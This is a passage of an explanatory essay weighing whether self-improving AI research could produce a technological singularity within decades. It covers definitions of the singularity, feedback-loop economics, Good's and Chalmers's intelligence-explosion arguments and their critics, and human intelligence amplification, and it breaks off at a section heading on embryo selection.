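# Whether a self-improving research pipeline could reach a technological singularity within decades

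## What would count as a singularity, and what is a self-improving research pipeline?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds greater than today's advance technology so fast that ordinary prediction fails. In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased his colleague John von Neumann on accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and their intelligence rises rapidly. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) drew on von Neumann and Good and expected superhuman intelligence within about thirty years.

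AI systems now do part of the research that produces the next AI systems. If they do more of it, and do it better, AI progress might speed itself up until it is far faster than change at a human pace. Whether this could lead to a singularity within decades depends on facts about research and computing, and on how "singularity" is defined, since people use the word for at least three different things.

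### Three meanings of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. A growth model has one if the modelled quantity, such as the capability of AI systems, rises past every finite level as it approaches a particular date. Hardly anyone who builds such models expects the real quantity to follow the curve all the way, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is unsure whether anyone in the field does. Modellers typically expect growth to depart from the curve earlier, much as an animal population grows exponentially until it gets overcrowded. The model can still be good if it fits a large stretch of the rise better than equally simple models do.

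Some measures, however, can go to infinity without anything strange happening in the world. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate reliability. It becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes at a given kind of task, which is the same event as its success rate reaching 100 per cent. So even a completed mathematical singularity may be a fairly modest change, depending on what is being measured.

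Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, instead meant a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned that natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world over generations, while people can run the trials in their heads thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would, he thought, leave humans about as far behind as humans left the other animals. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

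He also distinguished faster minds from better ones. He called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman, and he doubted that speed alone could match a better mind, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking might not produce one human insight.

Vinge's claim about prediction is easy to overstate, because some things remain predictable even when a smarter mind is involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gave the strong form of the claim when he wrote that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play chess at Deep Blue's level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. Anyone who calls a singularity "unpredictable" therefore needs to specify what cannot be predicted.

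The third meaning, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, concerns the pace of change. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. He holds that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. (Smooth compounding gives closer to 15,000, but the difference hardly affects the argument.) He says growth rates "will still be finite" but will look vertical, at least to people who have not merged with their machines.

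Yudkowsky compared three ideas that people often combine, Kurzweil's view, Vinge's view and Good's intelligence explosion, and found that their modest versions support one another but their bold versions conflict. If smooth historical curves let you describe the technology of 2099, then the future is not opaque in Vinge's sense. If machine minds take over research, there is no reason for the old curve, which human researchers produced, to continue at its old pace. Steady past acceleration is therefore weak evidence for a claim that the future will break with the past.

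The definition at the start of this section combines Vinge's superhuman minds and his idea that prediction fails with Kurzweil's emphasis on speed. It does not require anything to become infinite.

### The research pipeline

A research pipeline is the sequence of work that produces a new AI system. It begins with choosing ideas, which includes deciding which problems matter, which earlier results to trust, and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the remaining human advantage lies mainly in these decisions, which call for what researchers call taste or judgement.

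The next step is writing the code, and at Anthropic Claude now does most of this. The code is then used to run experiments, typically small and cheap tests of whether an idea deserves a larger run. Anthropic repeats a miniature version of this process with every new model. It gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success.

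The ideas that survive go into a training run, which uses computing power and data to produce a new model. AI also helps with more modest tasks at this stage, such as debugging. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag. The company then tests the new model, a step in which AI systems already judge other systems' work. Finally, it deploys the model, including to its own researchers.

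That last step makes the pipeline a loop, because the new model is then used to develop its successor. It writes the code and runs the experiments, and may eventually choose the ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, summarise this in a small causal diagram. The diagram centres on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure of this efficiency is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable for the same training compute, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. The economists call this the core feedback loop.

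Research has also always had a shorter feedback loop. Past discoveries can make the next one easier by supplying tools, or harder by using up the easy ideas.

Computing power, or compute, enters the diagram in several places. A laboratory needs it to train the final model, run experiments and run the AI researchers, and the same chip cannot do all three at once. Data is another input. There are also feedback loops through money, since a laboratory earns more revenue from a more capable model and uses it to buy more chips.

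Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes the software feedback loop from two hardware loops, in which AI improves chip technology or chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, which is the time needed to train a new model, and the chip production loop has the longest because it requires building a factory. The time one full round takes, called the generation time, varies enormously between loops.

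### Helping, automating and accelerating

"Recursive self-improvement" usually means AI helping to make better AI, which then helps more. Writers disagree about how much AI must contribute for the term to apply. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened yet. Ord applies it to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where they do none, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues found the usage so inconsistent that they used other terms in their analysis. Ord's broad sense is more useful because it lets people agree that a loop exists while they argue about its strength. Anthropic's narrower sense can then be called complete recursive self-improvement.

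An AI system that assists research makes human researchers more productive, but they are still necessary. Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable when AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, a laboratory might still employ people because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that the growth rate keeps rising even though outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay fixed. The term describes the course of progress, regardless of who does the work. If a laboratory doubles its chips every year and its models improve faster and faster, progress is accelerating, but the added chips may be causing the acceleration.

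Automating research might not be enough to set off such an acceleration. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed stock of chips and all its researchers are AI systems. In the first year they double algorithmic efficiency. If the gain applies to running AI systems as well as to training them, the same chips can now run twice as many researchers. But they made the easy discoveries first, and each doubling takes four times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers and four times as much work, the second doubling takes two years. The third takes four and the fourth eight, so progress slows down even though the research is fully automated.

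If each doubling instead takes only 50% more work than the last, the second takes nine months and the third under seven. The degree of automation is the same in both cases, but ideas get harder to find at different rates. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines able to design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues object that diminishing returns or a shortage of some other input could prevent it.

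They state the condition in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. If 1 per cent more researchers make 0.5 per cent more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

For a loop with several steps, the elasticities multiply. To use made-up figures, if 1 per cent more algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up the discovery of improvements by 0.8 per cent, the core loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total also includes the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which is negative if they mainly make further discoveries harder. If the total is above 1, acceleration is self-sustaining. If it is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant rate. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises,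 and growth eventually stops unless something outside the loop sustains it.

This condition only requires the number of human researchers to stay fixed, so in principle progress could sustain its own acceleration with people still working in the laboratory. The condition can also hold for a while and then fail, because elasticities change as a loop runs into scarce inputs or exhausts one kind of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts for that reason.

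### Shapes of growth

Words like "explosive" can describe several growth curves that eventually diverge widely. The four in the table all start at 2 and reach 4 after ten years.

| Growth | Rule in this example | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 2 every ten years | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.8 | 6 | 8 |
| Exponential | doubles every ten years | 2 | 4 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 8 | 16 |
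| Doubly exponential | squares every ten years | 2 | 4 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 16 | 256 |
| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 | 4 | 8 | 40 | infinite | – |

Only the hyperbola has a mathematical singularity. Its doublings take ten years, then five, then two and a half, and so on, so infinitely many fit into the first twenty years. The doubly exponential curve grows very fast but has a finite value on every date.

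Halfway to year 10, the four values are 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.7. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish these values with confidence, so a few years of data will rarely show which curve progress is following.

Economists usually write the growth of a quantity A as Ȧ = kAᵖ, where Ȧ is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant. The exponent p is the elasticity of Ȧ to A. A value of 0 gives the linear row, 1 gives the exponential row, and anything above 1 gives a hyperbola, so every self-sustaining acceleration in this family ends in a mathematical singularity. Ord objects that this result comes from the choice of equation. The rule Ȧ = kA log A gives doubly exponential growth. Its elasticity falls towards 1 but always stays above it, and A never becomes infinite.

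He also gives a simpler warning, that growth can keep accelerating without becoming infinite in finite time. A measure that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after would do this if the pattern continued. The term "intelligence explosion" can also mislead, because Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while an explosion in Good's looser sense can be dramatic but finite.

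### How much, in what measure, by when

In 1993, Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't specify how to measure intelligence, so people can still argue over whether the means existed by 2023.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. Ord sees no obvious reason to consider either measure the right one. Current models of AI research mostly measure progress by algorithmic efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord says they describe a "labour explosion", in which more and more AI workers run on the same hardware. This is closer to Vinge's example of a dog's mind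 run at high speed than to his strongly superhuman mind. Runaway gains in efficiency, or in the particular skills that AI research needs, might leave much of technology advancing at its old pace.

A practical way to measure progress is in years of progress at today's pace. Kurzweil uses a similar unit, and so does Ord when he supposes that AI speeds up AI research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve. Each calendar year would then bring a decade of human-only progress, which he thinks could be dangerous even without singular growth. But this speedup is in AI research, and a technological singularity concerns technology as a whole. A fair reading of the definition requires roughly a century of general technological progress, at the present pace, within ten years, with minds more capable than ours doing much of the work. The century is a convention, and others could use thirty or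 three hundred years instead, provided they say so.

"Within decades" also needs defining. It could mean roughly 10, 30 or 50 years, which would be the mid-2030s, mid-2050s or mid-2070s. Ten years is enough time for many rounds of new software but very few rounds of new chip factories. Fifty years is about two human generations, long enough for slower routes to greater intelligence to start to matter.

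## Does an intelligence explosion follow once machines can design better machines?

### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The case for an intelligence explosion began as a very short argument. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest fits into a few numbered steps:

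1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Anyone who accepts the definition, and agrees that designing machines is intellectual work, has to accept that such a machine would design machines better than people do. It is harder to show that an explosion would follow. The machine would first have to design something better than itself, and so far we know only that it designs better than we do.

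The philosopher David Chalmers closed this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that a machine more intelligent than people can design a better machine than the best one people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so can each machine after that. Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit.

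A bigger gap in Good's argument is that it does not specify how much better each machine is than the last. An improvement of 50 per cent counts as "better", but so does one of a thousandth of 1 per cent. An explosion requires a premise that Good never wrote down, that each gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in design ability. Then a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. Without this premise, the gains can shrink at each step, and an endless series of better machines may never become much more intelligent than the first.

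### From AI to AI++

Chalmers gave a longer version of the argument that states the missing premise explicitly. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three steps, each with a time span.

| Step | Claim | Time span | Main support |
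|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | There will be AI | within centuries | Blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, so deliberate design should manage it too |
| Extension | If there is AI, there will be AI+ | within decades | Engineers can usually improve a method that works |
| Amplification | If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | within decades | Good's argument, repeated over many generations |

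Chalmers chose these spans to be cautious. He thought "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the two later steps, but he wanted premises that a sceptic would find hard to reject. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He argued that superintelligence would follow within decades of human-level AI, not that a singularity would occur within decades of 2010. His claim could be true even if human-level AI took two hundred years.

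The extension step depends on how people first make AI. Some methods produce human-level intelligence but offer no obvious way to go further. Biological reproduction is one, since people can't produce geniuses by improving how they reproduce. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may be another, because past a certain point, making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning looks much easier to extend, since people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

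The amplification step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This states more carefully a premise that Good left implicit. Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold forever, or for every possible kind of machine. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and a hundred times human intelligence counts as superintelligence, then 49 generations are enough, and the argument still works if the thesis fails at the fiftieth.

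He qualifies every step with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be one, and so would a ban on the research, or a machine that had no wish to build its successor. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is the likeliest reason for an explosion not to happen. (When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they mostly agreed that their government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.)

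Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the capacity at all. The choice matters a lot for forecasting, because if a shortage of chips is merely a defeater, the argument can be sound even if the explosion never happens.

### How steady improvement can reach a ceiling

The table compares growth in intelligence with and without proportionality. Suppose the first system scores 100 on some measure of intelligence and each system designs the next. The first row follows the proportionality thesis. The second follows Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, in which a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. In the third, the gain shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 per cent.

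| Gain per generation | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 161 | 259 | 673 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 100 | 110 | 116 | 118 | 121 | 121 | 121 | about 121 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 100 | 110 | 116 | 119 | 125 | 133 | 142 | none |

Every machine in the table designs a better machine, so all three rows satisfy Good's stated premises, but only the first row shows an explosion. In the second, improvement never stops, but no machine scores above about 121. In the third, where gains shrink gently, the score has no ceiling but takes over 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns can therefore lead to either a ceiling or slow, unlimited growth, and the absence of a ceiling does not guarantee an explosion.

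If the gains in intelligence shrink so that their total converges, producing generations faster doesn't raise the limit. Chalmers describes a separate argument, the speed explosion, in which AI designers double the speed of computers after every two years of their own thinking time. The first doubling takes two calendar years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so an infinite number of generations fits into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows without limit within those four years. But if the gains halve as they do in the middle row, intelligence reaches only 121 in the same period. Chalmers replies that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion, which seems right.

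### Evidence from brains and economies

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He suggests that a 10 per cent increase in the relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

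In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) raises three objections to this example. First, the example covers only one moment, at the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Second, it is unclear whether the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's achievement is itself a reason to think it was large. Third, the example conflates intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design computers.

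The evolution of the brain provides a longer record. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, and a human brain is roughly three times as large as a chimpanzee's, but humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked what we can learn from such cases about the returns on putting more resources into thinking.

Yudkowsky draws on the evolution of brain size in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a larger one only while the extra tissue helps survival and reproduction more than it harms them. If the benefits had dropped off quickly, brains would have stopped growing. Our ancestors' brains instead kept growing over the last few million years. Yudkowsky concludes that the marginal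 returns to brain size were increasing over that period, presumably because the brain's wiring, its "software", was improving too.

Evolution from apes to humans didn't stall, even though natural selection itself did not improve as a design process. A design process that improves with every round might therefore do even better.

The evolutionary record is better evidence than one comparison with Turing, since it covers a long stretch of improvement. But it shows a rising return in reproductive success, and a human may out-compete the neighbours by being only slightly cleverer. A richer diet would also have made large brains easier to sustain. The record ends at the human level, so it does not cover the further improvement that Good's argument is about.

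The economist Robin Hanson draws a different lesson from human success. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, he and Yudkowsky debated "foom", the idea that an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson attributes much of the human advantage to culture, the ability to pass on and build up what many separate people have learned. He thinks innovation works the same way. Most of it consists of small improvements made by many people in many firms, who copy each other and trade. A single AI project that tried to outgrow the world on its own ideas would be competing with everyone else's combined.

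Yudkowsky doubts that large groups of people combine their intelligence so well. In his reply for MIRI, he cites a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated through an online forum with four chess masters leading them. Thousands of brains communicating through slow human speech are not equivalent to one brain thousands of times as powerful, but AI systems might share what they know far more directly. Chess is a rather favourable example for him, because a game needs one coherent plan, while much research divides into separate experiments that different people can run in parallel.

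Hanson's point is a strong argument against the scenario in which one machine in one building overtakes everyone in a week, but a much weaker one against the idea that AI research could speed itself up. If progress consists of many small innovations, a very large number of AI researchers would be a good way to produce them. The loop would then run through a whole industry, with delays while ideas travel between companies, and the question of proportionality would apply to the industry as a whole.

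### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the burden of proof

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would sustain accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that should be given a low probability until its defenders offer many excellent reasons to believe it.

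This burden is heavier for stronger claims. Thorstad is considering machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he notes that even a doubling every two years would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold increase. Most advocates propose something faster. The claim that a century of ordinary technological progress could happen in ten years is much smaller and can rest on weaker evidence. Chalmers also places a burden on opponents by asking them to identify which obstacle would stop the process.

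Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish early and each later catch takes longer. For instance, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research in the United States fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problems, not in who works on them.

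That seems correct, but research that gets harder can still speed up if the software loop supplies extra AI researchers fast enough. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. So the fishing argument doesn't establish whether difficulty or research effort grows faster.

Another worry is that bottlenecks would limit the speedup. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Yudkowsky replies that such a limit need not be low. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who cannot do new physical experiments, and guesses that progress would still be perhaps fifty times faster.

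Thorstad's arithmetic is a useful check on this guess. A fiftyfold speedup from brains a thousand times as fast implies that only about 2 per cent of today's research time goes on things that faster thinking can't shorten. If the true share were 20 per cent, because researchers spend a day a week waiting for experiments to finish, the speedup could never exceed five. The two writers agree about the principle, and the disagreement comes down to a percentage that someone could measure. (The physical limits on chips and energy raise the same issue in another form.)

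Thorstad's last major criticism is of a model in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimisation power (the amount of good design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort required for one more unit of intelligence). If a machine does all the design work, design effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, which means intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

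Bostrom argues for falling recalcitrance by supposing that computing systems have doubled in capacity every eighteen months on roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that semiconductor research effort had to grow about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to sustain Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip). He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

This conclusion depends on the unit. Doubling every two years over those 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by roughly three million. Effort grew only eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still give hyperbolic growth after the correction.

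Thorstad has a good reason to think that an intelligence explosion wouldn't follow. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponentially more computing power has brought roughly linear gains on the usual scores, so by those scores each further unit of progress took more effort than the last. The argument has shifted from how hard research is to how progress should be measured.

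### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, argues in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* that a mind can't improve itself in isolation, because intelligence always belongs to a wider system of body, environment and culture. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language, and a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive a few days. People with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. In his view, it is civilisation that improves itself, mostly through external tools such as books and computers, and its pace is roughly steady because other parts of the system always limit progress.

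Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that there is no such thing as general intelligence.

Yudkowsky replies that we face the problems of an orderly world, where the past is a guide to the future, rather than all possible problems. In such a world, some methods are plainly more general than others. For example, when predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased, a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance works for one particular coin. A rule that learns from the observed frequency soon does almost as well on that coin and also works for all the others. A person can also notice a repeating pattern in the results, which the frequency rule misses. By the same standard, humans are more general than octopuses. One sign of this is that humans have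 walked on the Moon, although evolution never prepared them to live there.

His argument about geniuses is also persuasive. The most intelligent people have brains of about the same size and design as everyone else's, so we can infer little from their limited success about minds that are much larger or faster. Similarly, the limits of the cleverest chimpanzee are no guide to whether humans can build a rocket.

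Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero is less convincing. The program learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and in three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over centuries. He sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't overtake human science in a similar way. But Go has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always tell who won. Most sciences have to test ideas in the physical world, where faster computers don't speed up the processes being studied.

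AI research lies somewhere between Go and biology. Much of it happens on computers, and a program can check whether a piece of code runs faster. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that recent gains in coding and mathematics come largely from training on tasks that a computer can grade. He doesn't think it follows that the models are getting better at everything else self-improvement would require, such as dropping a line of research that has clearly failed.

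Chollet is right that a mind needs experience, but his argument doesn't show that it needs a lot. As Yudkowsky says, an AI might learn to control an octopus body in three days, and then its dependence on a body would hardly matter. AI research depends on experiments, and whether they slow it down depends on how long they take and how much computing power they use.

### Scales, fast dogs and the human threshold

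The computer scientist Toby Walsh accepts that machines may become more intelligent than people, but in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) he gives several reasons why a singularity may not follow. He treats the singularity as exponential growth of intelligence on some reasonable scale.

One of his objections is that the shape of growth depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does for chess programs. Chalmers fully concedes this, saying that for any measure on which his own argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. The shrinking gains in the table also depend on the scale. A score that slowly approaches 121 could correspond to an error rate that halves in every generation, so the number of tasks completed per mistake would double each time, without limit.

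Other critics go further and deny that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges such a ranking because a system may be brilliant at one task and fail at an obvious one.

 

Chalmers makes the argument without relying on the word "intelligence". It requires only some ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still, and a link between that ability and others we care about. For example, programming might amplify itself and be linked to scientific reasoning. This improves the argument because programming is much easier to test than intelligence. It also makes the link a separate question, since programming ability could explode while the ability to cure diseases or settle wars hardly improved. Chalmers calls the strength of these links a substantive open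 question, but suspects they are strong enough that any explosion would be interesting.

Walsh also uses a version of Vinge's fast-thinking dog, which he says will never beat a decent human at chess. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) replies that an AI may develop more powerful mental representations, and so surpass people in the quality of its thinking as well as the speed. The dog example does little to weaken Good's argument, which was about better designs. It is a stronger objection to forecasts that consider only how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, or how fast they work.

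Another of Walsh's six arguments is that believers in a singularity are anthropocentric, because they often treat the human level as a critical threshold. This criticism has some merit. Chalmers notes that a self-improving process could in principle start well below the human level, if a system had the right abilities. The threshold that matters is the point at which machines can do AI research, and human ability marks it only because people now do that work. A machine could cross it while remaining worse than people at many other things. Roman Yampolskiy examined all of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) and came to similar conclusions, though he gave more weight to the possibility that a singularity will happen.

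### The premise that needs measuring

Good's argument fails as a proof because its premises allow for a ceiling on intelligence just above the first machine's level. It works if the proportionality thesis holds for enough generations of machines. Whether it does is an empirical question that can't be settled by defining intelligence. Researchers have to measure, in AI research itself, how much each improvement in AI speeds up further improvement compared with the previous round, while computing power and human staff stay the same.

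In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate that Anthropic had commissioned. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks over the past year by as much as would previously have taken two years, and that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the estimate is right, AI has already made AI research considerably faster. Testing the proportionality thesis would also require an estimate of how much the resulting models speed up the next round of research.

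## Could human intelligence be amplified fast enough to start the process?

Good's argument would work just as well if the better designers were people. More intelligent researchers could find better ways of raising intelligence, their successors could do the same, and the gains might compound as they would for machines. Intelligence amplification means raising people's effective intelligence through biology, education, tools or direct links to computers. Its early advocates expected useful results well before machines could think for themselves. The main difficulty is time, because several of the methods would not produce results until a child had grown up.

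### The case for starting with people

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. He based this partly on a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or instructing an assistant. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements to a common form, and then saw the answer within seconds.

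If a computer did all of that preparation instantly, the remaining 15 per cent would still limit the speedup to a factor of about 6.7. One man's diary is weak evidence for any exact figure, though Licklider feared that his habits were typical. He also noticed that he often chose problems according to whether the clerical work was manageable. Better tools would have let him attempt different problems, so the true limit could be higher.

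Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most thinking in the distant future. Before that, he expected a period in which people and computers would make the main advances together. A group studying research for the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

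In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, called for research on boosting people's capability to deal with complex, urgent problems. A shorter version, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), counted both faster and better understanding as increases in capability. By this standard, a person with a good computer is more capable than the same person without one, even though their brain is unchanged.

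Vinge treated intelligence amplification as a separate path to the singularity, and thought it was very likely much easier than AI alone. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on what we have should be easier than first working out what we are and then constructing a machine to match. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought that the Internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might lead to a singularity before anything else did.

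Starting with a brain that already works helps less than Vinge supposed. Nobody has a readable design for the brain, and anyone who changes how a brain develops must wait many years to find out whether the change helped, whereas a programmer can change a piece of software and test it the same day.

### Which methods are fast?

The table sorts the main methods by how long they would take to affect research. The times for genetic methods include the years needed to raise and train the child.

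| Method | Delay before it affects research | Likely size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and human–AI teams | months to years | large, and rising as the machines improve |
| Drugs | hours | small |
| Brain–computer interfaces | unknown | unknown for healthy people |
| Better schooling | up to about 25 years | modest |
| Embryo selection | about 30 years | a few IQ points at present |
| Gene editing | about 30 years once it works | small for each edit |
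| Iterated embryo selection | about 35 years once it works | potentially very large |

Tools are the only method in the table with both a short delay and a large effect. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments to find out what the combination could do. Such teams did later compete, and for some years a good one could beat a computer playing alone. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little. Licklider expected thinking in general to follow a similar course, with people and computers working together until machines did better by themselves.

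Human–AI teams provide only limited evidence about amplification as a separate route, because the person's abilities stay roughly the same from year to year while the software improves. If the team's research keeps speeding up, that is the software feedback loop with a person still inside it. Such a team could start an intelligence explosion, but the explosion would depend on the same returns to AI research as one without people.

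Drugs act quickly, but their benefits don't compound. Caffeine or a prescription stimulant may help a tired researcher concentrate, but a second dose doesn't add the same benefit, and no known drug turns an average scientist into an outstanding one. Education has much larger effects, and a society with better schools can train better teachers. But a reform that begins with five-year-olds won't affect research until those children are in their late twenties.

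It is harder to judge whether brain–computer interfaces could amplify intelligence. Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and present-day implants do let some paralysed people control a cursor, but these devices restore an ability that most people already have. To go further, Vinge considered connecting a computer to the optic nerve, which he thought might carry about a million bits per second, enough to transmit a novel in roughly four seconds.

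Nobody could understand a novel in four seconds, however, and healthy eyes already deliver information to the brain quickly. Faster input helps only if input is the bottleneck. Output may be a better target. Engelbart pointed out that a person affects the world essentially through limited "motor channels", such as speech and hand movements. A direct link might widen these channels, but it would not speed up thinking.

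Vinge also saw that adding a new fast connection to the brain would be much harder than taking over one it already has. He suggested placing electrodes in the embryo while the brain was still forming, starting with experiments on animals. If a very powerful interface requires this, it would face the same delay as the genetic methods, because its first users would have to grow up before they could do research.

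### Choosing the best of several embryos

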